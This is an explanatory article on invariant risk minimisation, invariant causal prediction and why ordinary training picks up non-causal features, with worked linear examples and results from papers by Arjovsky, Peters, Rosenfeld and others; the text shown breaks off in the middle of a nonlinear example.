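# Invariant risk minimisation and causal-parent methods for out-of-distribution generalisation: assumptions and limits beyond linear models

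## What is out-of-distribution generalisation, and what do causes have to do with it?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well in settings whose data differ systematically from its training data. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a model that minimises its average error will use any pattern that predicts the label (the quantity it has to output), and some of those patterns hold only in the settings the training data came from. Since about 2015, some statisticians and machine-learning researchers have tried to address this problem using causation. They reason that a label's relation to its direct causes should survive changes that break other correlations. Their methods come with proofs for linear models, but it is much less clear how much of the theory carries over to neural networks.

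*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

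The cow on the beach comes from real photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran through a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 on an alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels mentioned water, beach and seashore and no cow. A few pictures are only anecdotal evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The team trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it at those same locations on other days and at nine new ones. The error rate rose from 19% at the familiar locations to 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate still more than doubled at the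 new locations, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. These error rates come from a 2018 classifier and are now out of date, but the dataset is still in use, for instance in *WildIng* (2026), which tests wildlife-recognition models across regions.

### Risk in one environment and risk in the worst one

A loss function $\ell$ scores a prediction against the true label, for example with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or with the squared difference when the label is a number. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the distribution that produces the data. Because that distribution is unknown, the standard approach is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on a sample instead. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that if the set of candidate functions is not too rich for the amount of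 data, a low average loss on the sample implies, with high probability, a low risk on future data. This guarantee requires every example, past and future, to be an independent draw from one distribution. It no longer applies when, for example, the training cows stood in pasture and a new cow stands on a beach.

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of inputs and labels: a place, a period, a data source, an experimental condition. Many papers call it a domain. Write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for the inputs and labels in environment $e$. The risk of a predictor $f$ there is

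$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

ERM pools the examples from all the training environments and minimises the average loss, which discards information about how the environments differ. In the cow example, suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture, and 90% in another's. This difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass can change, but shuffling the two collections together removes that evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that such shuffling is routine, and that the makers of MNIST, a well-known dataset of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed the writers across its training and test sets.

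The quantity that the causal methods try to keep low is the out-of-distribution risk,

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment under consideration, including ones that no one has observed. The training environments are a small part of it.

Taking the maximum makes this a worst-case goal. Suppose that in the two countries above, camels stand in desert as often as cows stand in pasture. A rule that looks only at the background errs on 20% of the pictures in the first country and 10% in the second, so it does better on average, at 15%, than a rule that looks only at the animal's shape and errs on 18% everywhere. Now suppose there is a third environment, a coast where only 5% of the animals have their usual background. The background rule errs there 95% of the time, so its out-of-distribution risk is 95%,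 against 18% for the shape rule. But if one in a thousand of the pictures the model will ever be given is coastal, the background rule still makes fewer mistakes in total. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) state in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the aim is not to minimise expected risk over environments, for which ERM and related methods already serve. Worst-case risk suits someone who cannot say how often the odd environments will turn up, or for whom failure in any one of them is unacceptable.

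Whether a predictor can generalise out of distribution also depends on which environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains. If it can contain any distribution, including one where people call cows "camels", every predictor can fail. If it contains only the training environments, there is nothing new to generalise to. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, warn that the error can be arbitrarily large when the observed environments don't cover all the possible ones. We therefore need assumptions about which changes are possible, and causal models can supply them.

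### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model describes how each variable in a system gets its value. It has one equation per variable,

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{Pa}(X_i), N_i),$$

in which $N_i$ is random noise and $\text{Pa}(X_i)$, the parents of $X_i$, are the variables that directly cause it. The arrow means assignment: the right-hand side produces the left, and changing the left by hand does nothing to the right. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which for present purposes contains no loops. The causal parents of the label are simply the variables in the label's own equation.

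Three variables are enough to see how this works. Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations, where altitude influences average temperature. Add the heating fuel that nearby households burn, and there is a chain from a cause (altitude) through the label (temperature) to an effect (fuel). Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical model of the same shape:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

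The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. $X_1$ is the cause, $Y$ the label and $X_2$ the effect. Fuel consumption predicts temperature without causing it, and $X_2$ predicts $Y$ in the same way. Such a variable is called a non-causal feature. Many papers would call its correlation with the label "spurious". Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because the correlation is not accidental when the label causes the feature.

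An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. It may fix a variable at a constant or only alter the function or the noise. Interventions can happen without an experimenter. For example, the fuel equation changes if a government pays for home insulation, and the altitude equation changes if a weather service builds new stations in the mountains. Each intervention produces a new distribution over all the variables, and therefore a new environment.

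In the numerical model with $\sigma^2 = 10$, predicting that $Y$ equals $X_1$ gives an expected squared error of 10, the variance of the noise in $Y$. Predicting that $Y$ equals its effect, $X_2$, gives an error of only 1, so anyone who looked only at this environment would choose the second rule. But if an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, the error of the second rule jumps to about $10^{12}$, while that of the first is still 10. Since an intervention can set $X_2$ to any number, every linear rule that gives $X_2$ some weight has infinite out-of-distribution risk.

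The rule based on $X_1$ holds across environments because the interventions left the equation for $Y$ unchanged. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general principle. Write the label's equation as $Y \leftarrow g(\text{Pa}(Y), \varepsilon)$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of the parents. An intervention on a variable other than $Y$ may change how often the parents take each value, but it doesn't change $g$ or the distribution of $\varepsilon$. So for any given values of the parents, the label has the same distribution in every environment. In the weather station example, Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature can differ between them because it depends on where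 each country put its stations. Trygve Haavelmo discussed this idea in economics in 1944, and the later literature calls it autonomy or modularity.

The principle holds only under conditions that are easy to violate. It requires all of the label's direct causes, because changes in an omitted cause can appear as changes in the relation between the label and the remaining causes. A hidden variable that influences both a parent and the label can make the label's noise dependent on that parent. Interventions must also leave the label's own equation unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this last condition slightly by allowing the variance of the label's noise to differ between environments within a finite range, provided that the expected label given its parents stays the same.

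An invariant feature is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, and an environmental feature is one whose relation differs between environments. Causal parents, taken together, are invariant under the conditions above, but an invariant feature need not be causal. A non-causal feature can also be invariant if none of the environments changes its link to the label. If all the training environments are identical, every feature is invariant across them.

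With photographs, it is also hard to say what causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in most image classification the picture causes the label, because a person looks at the picture and writes "cow". For handwritten digits, one can argue that the label causes the picture, because the writer had a number in mind before writing it. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model the label produces the features, but they remark that one can just as easily view the causation in the other direction. For images, then, what counts as a "causal parent" is partly a modelling decision, and the assumption that matters is invariance.

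### What the learner gets to see

So far the causes have been measured variables. Whether they are measured affects what one can prove more than almost anything else does, and the literature divides into three setups.

In the first setting, the causal variables are columns of a table, such as altitude, rainfall or the activity of a gene. The learner has to decide which columns to use. Peters and colleagues work in this setting.

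In the linear-mixing setup, the learner sees only weighted sums of the underlying variables. Let $Z_1$ be a cause of the label and $Z_2$ an effect, and suppose that two instruments record $Z_1 + Z_2$ and $Z_1 - Z_2$. Choosing columns can't isolate the cause, because each column contains some of the effect, but averaging the two readings recovers $Z_1$ exactly. This averaging is an example of a representation, usually written $\Phi$, which is a function that maps the input to the features the final predictor uses. If the final predictor is $w$, the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove their main theorem in this setup, assuming that some linear map recovers the $Z_1$ part.

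In the hidden-variable setup, the causal variables are unobserved and generate the pixels or text. A camera, for example, turns animals, light and landscape into an image. Rosenfeld and colleagues write this as $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $z_c$ are the invariant features and $z_e$ the environmental features. The function $f$ can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that different features never produce the same image. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) argues that, in the example of cows and camels, causal assumptions are unlikely to hold for the pixels but could hold for the underlying variables.

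*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) states that those variables and their causal model cannot be learned together from passively observed data alone. It proves that they can be learned, under mild assumptions, from pairs of samples taken before and after an unknown random intervention. Predicting a label across environments requires only the invariant features, not the full causal graph, so the impossibility result does not show that the methods discussed here must fail. It does suggest that they will need either varied environments or further assumptions.

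"Beyond linear" can mean three things, and a result about one may not apply to another. The label's equation may be nonlinear, as when a crop's yield rises with rainfall and then falls. With tabular data this is mostly a statistical difficulty, because the stability argument above never used linearity. Peters and colleagues state it for a general $g$ before narrowing their main results to linear Gaussian models. The mixing may also be nonlinear, as with a camera. Finally, the learned representation $\Phi$ may be nonlinear, as it is whenever $\Phi$ is an ordinary neural network, however simple the data. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the invariant features, so the trouble in their nonlinear results comes from the mixing and the representation.

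### The order of events

Peters and colleagues circulated invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2015, though it is usually cited as 2016. It tests which sets of variables predict the label in the same way in every environment. In July 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues tried to carry the idea over to neural networks with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a representation on which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment. They had a proof for linear data and said they had not managed to extend it. In October 2020 Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that with nonlinear mixing IRM can fail unless the test data resemble the training data, which is when it is least needed. In January 2021 Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical version of IRM can do worse than ERM on a problem with just two binary inputs.

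According to the web page for the IRM paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, last edited in April 2022, making IRM work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but it is too early to give up. Researchers were still publishing new variants in 2025, including the one in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*.

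## Why does ordinary training pick up features that do not cause the label?

A feature can predict a label without causing it for three reasons. The label may cause the feature, as when a model predicts temperature from fuel consumption. Something else may cause both. Or the way people collected the data may link the two, even though they are unrelated in the wider population.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, illustrate common causes and selection with online reviews. For a common cause, suppose a model must predict a product review's "helpful" votes from its text. Books may attract more cheerful reviews than clothes do, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote. A cheerful tone then predicts votes, although rewriting a review in a more cheerful tone would not get it more votes. For selection, take a dataset of films with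 at least 100 reviews each, and suppose that romantic comedies usually get that many but horror films do so only when they are excellent. Even if half the films in each genre are good, every horror film in the dataset is good, so a mention of zombies becomes evidence of quality. As a similar example from medicine, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, cite models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays that relied on where the image came from and not on the lungs.

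These links can change while every causal relation stays the same. Books may be rare in the training data and common later, or the film site may drop its threshold. A link could even reverse. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of restaurant reviews in which pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaints, but the opposite could easily hold somewhere else.

The causal structure also affects the remedy. Veitch and colleagues prove that if only a common cause links tone to votes, the outputs of a predictor that ignores tone must be statistically independent of tone. If instead the label causes the text, as when a critic's opinion of a film shapes the review, the outputs must be independent of the unwanted feature among reviews with the same rating. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and training for the wrong one can discard useful information.

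### What least squares does with an effect of the label

The case where the label causes the feature is the easiest to calculate. Take again the three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $Y = X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 = Y + N_2$, and write $s$ for the variance that $X_1$ and $N_Y$ share. Least squares looks for the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that minimise the expected value of $(Y - \alpha_1 X_1 - \alpha_2 X_2)^2$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

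$$s\,\alpha_1 + s\,\alpha_2 = s, \qquad s\,\alpha_1 + (2s+1)\,\alpha_2 = 2s,$$

and therefore

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

The effect gets most of the weight whenever $s$ is greater than 1. Knowing $X_1$ leaves an uncertainty about $Y$ with variance $s$, while $X_2$ measures $Y$ with an error of variance 1, and least squares weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance. The training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Separate regressions in each give these weights:

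| Inputs used | $s = 10$ | $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. But ERM fits a single model to the pooled data. Because the equations above are linear in $s$, pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same weights as a single environment with $s = 15$, which are 1/16 on the cause and 15/16 on the effect. This rule has a mean squared error of about 0.94 on the pooled data, compared with 15 for the rule that predicts $Y = X_1$.

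Now let an intervention fix $X_2$ at a constant $c$. The expected squared error of the pooled rule becomes

$$s + \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^2 (s + c^2).$$

With $s = 10$ and $c = 0$, the error is 18.8, hardly better than the 20 from always predicting zero. With $c$ equal to a million, it is about $8.8 \times 10^{11}$, while the causal rule's error is still 10.

### More data and worst-case training

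A larger sample doesn't help here, because 1/16 and 15/16 are the exact weights for an infinite one. Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general result for a family of linear and polynomial models that contain hidden common causes or effects of the label. In those models, ERM does not converge to the invariant predictor however much data it gets. It does converge to the right predictor under covariate shift, where the environments differ in how often each input occurs but the label has the same distribution given the whole input. In that case, neither ERM nor IRM has a clear advantage in the number of examples it needs. Their experiments on variants of Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted digits, agreed with these results.

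More varied data can help, but only if the variation happens to cancel. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), alters the example so that $X_2 = \beta Y + N_2$, with every noise variance equal to 1. The training environments have $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, and a test environment might have $\beta = -200$. Pooling gives weights of about 0.18 on the cause and 0.054 on the effect, which produce a squared error of about 277 in the test environment, compared with 1 for the causal rule. If the training environments had instead been $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = -10$ in equal parts, the correlations between $X_2$ and the other variables would have averaged to zero, and ERM would have ignored $X_2$. The change from 10 to 20 is equally good evidence that the link is unstable, but ERM does not use it.

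Arjovsky describes ERM as the best available choice when the training and test environments are random draws from one population of environments, the goal is low average error, and nothing else is known about how the environments are related. These conditions poorly describe a problem with two or three training environments and a test environment outside their range.

Since the goal is to do well in the worst environment, an obvious alternative is to minimise the risk in the worst *training* environment. This is robust optimisation, and its usual objective is

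$$R^{\text{rob}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left( R^e(f) - r_e \right),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments and the constants $r_e$ make allowance for environments that are noisier than others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a minimiser of this objective is also a stationary point of a weighted average $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$, with weights that are zero or positive. The reason is simple. At the minimum, either one environment is the worst, so that the solution minimises its risk alone, or several are tied and no small change lowers all their risks at once. In the tied case some weighted sum of their gradients is zero. Robust optimisation therefore amounts to ERM with a different mixture of the same environments.

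In the original example it can even make matters worse. No linear rule's error decreases as $s$ increases, so with $r_e = 0$ the environment with $s = 20$ always determines the maximum. Minimising its risk puts a weight of 20/21 on the effect, slightly more than ERM's 15/16. Setting $r_e$ to the variance of the label, as some of the literature does, makes $s = 10$ the environment that determines the maximum and reduces the weight to 10/11. No mixture of the two environments can give a weight outside that range. Arjovsky describes this as the difference between interpolating among the training environments and extrapolating from them.

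### When the invariant feature is already enough

In the example, $X_2$ is useful because it contains information about $N_Y$, which $X_1$ lacks. Many image tasks seem different. The animal's shape is enough to tell whether it is a cow, so the pasture adds no information.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) name and define this distinction in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Let $\Phi^*(X)$ be the invariant features of an input $X$. They are *fully informative* if, in every environment, the label is independent of the rest of the input once $\Phi^*(X)$ is known, and *partially informative* if this fails in some environment. Fully informative features may still predict imperfectly, since the labels may contain random errors that cannot be predicted from the input. Ahuja and colleagues think that invariant features are fully informative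 in most datasets with human labels. An exception would be a photograph so blurred that the annotator had to guess the animal from the background. Labels can also come from a source other than the image, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example of predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the relation between image and label is more likely to shift.

When the invariant features only partly predict the label, a model has to use environmental features as well to minimise average error. This explanation doesn't apply when the invariant features predict the label fully. In the cow example, Arjovsky accepts that ERM should rely on shape given infinite data, because shape predicts the label perfectly and grass only 90% of the time. Trained networks nevertheless use the grass, which needs another explanation.

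Part of the answer is that many rules have the same training error. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals an invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$, which is 0 or 1, and an environmental feature $x_{\text{env}}$ usually agrees with it. Consider rules that predict 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\, x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{env}}\, x_{\text{env}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{env}}).$$

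Every rule with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{env}}|$ classifies all four combinations correctly. A rule with $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{env}} = 0.9$ does as well on them as one with $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{env}} = 0$, but it gives the wrong answer when a new environment contains $x_{\text{env}} = 2$ with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0$. Since these rules have the same error rate on the four combinations, which one is learned depends on the training procedure.

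### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on deliberately easy tasks. The invariant features predict the label perfectly through a linear rule, and their distribution is the same in every environment. The environmental feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the invariant features given the label, and occupies its own coordinate of the input. These restrictions rule out most earlier explanations, which relied on invariant features that were noisy or harder to learn. ERM still failed on handwritten digits with an added two-valued "background colour". The stronger the correlation between colour and label in training, the less accurate a linear classifier was when tested with that correlation reversed.

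Nagarajan and colleagues start their analysis from the max-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest norm (the length of its weight vector) that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches this rule if it runs long enough. They observed that the rule's norm grows with the number of training examples. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

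The training set can be split into a majority whose background matches the label and a minority whose background doesn't. The minority is smaller, so it tends to contain fewer difficult cases. Suppose the hardest majority picture has a shape score of 0.2, the hardest minority picture has a shape score of 1, and the background counts as +1 or −1. A rule that uses shape alone needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest picture a score of 1. A rule with a weight of 5/3 on shape and 2/3 on background gives both pictures a score of 1, and its norm is about 1.8 rather than 5. The max-margin classifier is therefore the mixed rule. It makes no training errors, but it would misclassify the hard majority picture if the background were switched, because the score would then be 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

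Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let $\kappa$ be the norm needed to fit the minority from the invariant features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole training set in the same way. They prove that the weight on the environmental feature satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{env}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

When there are very few counterexamples, $\kappa$ is close to 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. As the correlation disappears, $\kappa$ approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to 0. The lower bound is positive only when $\kappa$ is below 1/4, so the theorem guarantees a failure only when the skew is strong.

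Gradient descent can also fail where the max-margin rule would not, because it takes so long to get there. Return to data with only four kinds of point, where shape and background each take the values +1 and −1 and shape always equals the label. The max-margin rule ignores the background here. Let $p$ be the share of examples whose background matches the label, and let $w$ and $v$ be the weights on shape and background. The exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss that most classifiers use, is

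$$p\,e^{-(w+v)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w-v)}.$$

At the start every example has the same loss, so the first step raises $v$ in proportion to $2p - 1$. Then $v$ settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the majority and minority contributions to its gradient cancel. Meanwhile $w$ continues to grow, but only logarithmically with training time. With $p = 0.9$, the ratio $v/w$ falls to 0.2 after about 400 units of time and reaches 0.1 only after about 100,000. At a ratio of 0.2, a test environment in which the background feature is more than five times as strong as in training can overturn the prediction. Nagarajan and colleagues prove similar logarithmic bounds for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, and call the effect a statistical skew.

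The theorems cover linear classifiers, so the group ran experiments to see whether neural networks have the same problem. To isolate the statistical skew, they made two copies of each image, one with an added feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the added feature, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

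Another of their experiments is harder to explain with the usual account of shortcuts. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and label, and tested on green photographs only. Accuracy fell by 20% or more. They trace the drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and the difference between two colour channels. They also show that linear models on the easy tasks do not rely on the environmental feature when neither skew is present. They do not claim this for deep networks, which they expect to fail in many other ways.

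### The pull towards simple features

Outside those easy tasks, the environmental feature is often simpler than the invariant one, which is another reason training picks it up. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a linear case with twice as many input dimensions as examples, where predicting the label from its cause takes weights of around a million and predicting it from its effect takes weights of around a millionth. Many rules fit such data exactly, and standard training procedures find one with small weights, which therefore relies on the effect.

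In a well-known 2020 test, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues trained neural networks on inputs that each joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph did not change their output, even with larger networks or ensembles. However, the same paper ranks a network's learned features and finds that the highest-ranked ones do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore learn a feature without using it in its predictions, a possibility also supported by experiments that retrain only the last layer.

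It is also unsettled whether gradient descent causes neural networks' bias towards simple functions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that networks with random weights already have this bias before any training, because of activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect simplicity to the amount of data. They treat learning as compression: a learner ends up with the model $p$ that minimises

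$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's inaccuracy costs. Take some invented numbers. A colour rule costs 500 bits plus 0.5 per example, and a shape rule costs 5,000 bits plus 0.05 per example. The colour rule is cheaper up to 10,000 examples and the shape rule beyond that. If a third rule also uses intricate clues to the environment, and costs 50,000 bits but nothing per example, it displaces shape at 900,000 examples. More data first removes a simple shortcut and then brings in a complicated one.

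Between the two thresholds, a bias towards simple rules protects the invariant feature, so this bias is not always harmful. This is consistent with earlier theory. Training can select the third rule only if the environmental clues improve on shape, which means that the invariant feature is partially informative. For that case, the 2020 paper by Ahuja and colleagues already implied that ERM would not reach the invariant predictor even with unlimited data.

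Marty and colleagues tested the idea on digits that carried both a colour and a small watermark from a bank of patterns specific to each environment. They varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features. This is a strong result for a single, partly synthetic task, but the predictions are not fully independent of network training. They estimate $L(p)$ from how quickly a network learns each feature when the others are scrambled, so the experiment mainly shows that ease of learning in isolation predicts which feature a network will use when several are available. The theory also assumes that each candidate rule uses its own separate features, and so predicts abrupt switches, but the trained networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features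 near each threshold.

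## How can causal parents be found from several environments?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, turns the stability of the label's equation into a statistical test. It needs a table with one column per candidate cause and a record of which environment each row came from. The user doesn't have to know which variables an intervention changed, or how. The procedure has three steps:

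1. For every subset $S$ of the candidate variables, including the empty set, test whether the label given $X_S$ has the same distribution in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Output the variables that appear in every subset kept.

For linear models, Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The slower test fits a regression to all but one environment, predicts the label in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The faster test fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals (the label minus its prediction) between environments. It rejects the subset if their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain.

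### A run on three variables

Take the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ again, with both weights equal to 1. In environment A, all three noise terms have variance 1. In environment B, an intervention raises the variance of $X_1$ to 4. In environment C, $X_1$ is back to normal but the noise in $X_2$ has variance 3. With unlimited data, regressing $Y$ on each subset gives:

| Inputs used | A | B ($X_1$ changed) | C ($X_2$ changed) |
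|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | residual variance 2 |
| $X_1$ | weight 1, residual variance 1 | weight 1, residual variance 1 | weight 1, residual variance 1 |
| $X_2$ | weight 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | weight 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | weight 0.40, residual variance 1.20 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | weights 0.50 and 0.50, residual variance 0.50 | weights 0.50 and 0.50, residual variance 0.50 | weights 0.75 and 0.25, residual variance 0.75 |

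All variables are normally distributed with mean zero, so a subset is invariant exactly when its weights and residual variance stay the same across environments.

Given A and B, ICP keeps $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$. The larger set passes because the equation for $X_2$ is the same in both environments. Only $X_1$ belongs to both sets, so ICP correctly outputs $\{X_1\}$. Given A and C, ICP keeps the empty set and $\{X_1\}$, whose intersection is empty, so it outputs no variables. The label has the same distribution in A and C, so ICP can't rule out from these two environments that neither variable causes it. Given all three environments, ICP keeps only $\{X_1\}$.

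A general theorem in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the causal parents are the unique minimal invariant set, but only under certain conditions on the environments. Larger sets that contain the parents can also be invariant. In the paper's simulations with eight variables and 1,000 observations, the test accepted such sets, as the theory predicts.

### The guarantee and its price

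Let $S^*$ be the true parents and $\hat{S}$ the output. If the test is valid, meaning that it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The parents $S^*$ satisfy the invariance hypothesis, so the test keeps $S^*$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. When it does, the intersection of all the kept subsets contains only parents. Errors on the other subsets don't affect this bound, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

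Peters and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated designs with 1,000 datasets each. ICP selected a false parent in at most 5% of datasets, as intended, while the other methods' false-selection rates reached 40% or more. But ICP was the best method for finding the complete set of parents in only 23 designs, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which uses non-normal noise but does not control the false-selection rate.

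The guarantee covers only false inclusions. A procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it, because the empty set is a subset of every set. ICP returns the empty set when it has only one environment, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that environments with little relevant variation have much the same effect, because many subsets then pass the invariance test and their intersection is small. With unlimited data, adding an environment can enlarge the output but never shrink it.

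For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the parents if each variable other than the label has an environment in which an intervention changes that variable alone. One extra environment is also enough if it randomly changes the noise in all of those variables at once. Intervening on a single parent is enough if every other parent has an arrow to it, except when the coefficients happen to cancel. Interventions on effects of the label are less useful because they only exclude those effects, as environment C did above.

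### What has to be true

ICP needs the conditions given earlier for a stable relation between the label and its parents, although it still works if the omitted parents behave like unchanging noise. A hidden common cause can make the test reject a true parent. Suppose that $X_1 \leftarrow H + N_1$ and $Y \leftarrow X_1 + H + N_Y$, where $H$ is unobserved and every variance is 1. The regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ has weight 1.5, because $X_1$ also carries information about $H$. If an intervention raises the variance of $N_1$ to 4, the weight falls to 1.2, so the test rejects $X_1$. Peters and colleagues describe a version that allows hidden common causes, provided that the environment does not affect them. It searches for weights that give the residuals the same distribution in every environment, but ordinary regression no longer finds those weights, and a brute-force search takes time exponential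 in the number of variables.

The environment must not be a consequence of the label. A study that predicts temperature from altitude can group weather stations by country, but not by fuel consumption, because temperature affects how much fuel is used. Cold stations would end up in the high-fuel group, so temperature at a given altitude would differ between the groups even though altitude has the same effect on temperature in both.

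The label's noise must also have the same distribution across environments. In the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The regression on the cause has the same weight in both, but the residual variance doubles, so the residual test rejects $\{X_1\}$. The test also rejects the other three subsets, so ICP returns no parents.

One remedy is to compare only the regression weights across environments, which lets the label's noise vary. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines invariance this way, but this weaker test can miss real differences. In one of the paper's examples, the label $Y$ has variance 1, and its effect is $X_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + N_2$ in one environment and $X_2 = 2Y + N_2$ in the other. Regressing $Y$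 on $X_2$ gives a weight of 0.4 in both, so $X_2$ looks invariant. Comparing the residual variances, which are 0.8 and 0.2, would reveal the difference. For cases where interventions affect the label in only a few environments, Peters and colleagues instead suggest accepting a subset of variables if it is invariant after leaving out some permitted number of environments.

When these assumptions fail, ICP often rejects every subset and returns the empty set, which is uninformative but not false. It can also accept a wrong set. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the output will then, with high probability, contain only direct or indirect causes of the label and none of its effects. The remaining requirement is that the environments vary enough. Violating it can make ICP miss parents but never causes a false inclusion.

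### Nonlinear equations

Both of the tests described so far assume that the label's equation is linear. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example where a linear test selects an effect of the label. The environment shifts $X_1$, and the other equations are

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + N_2,$$

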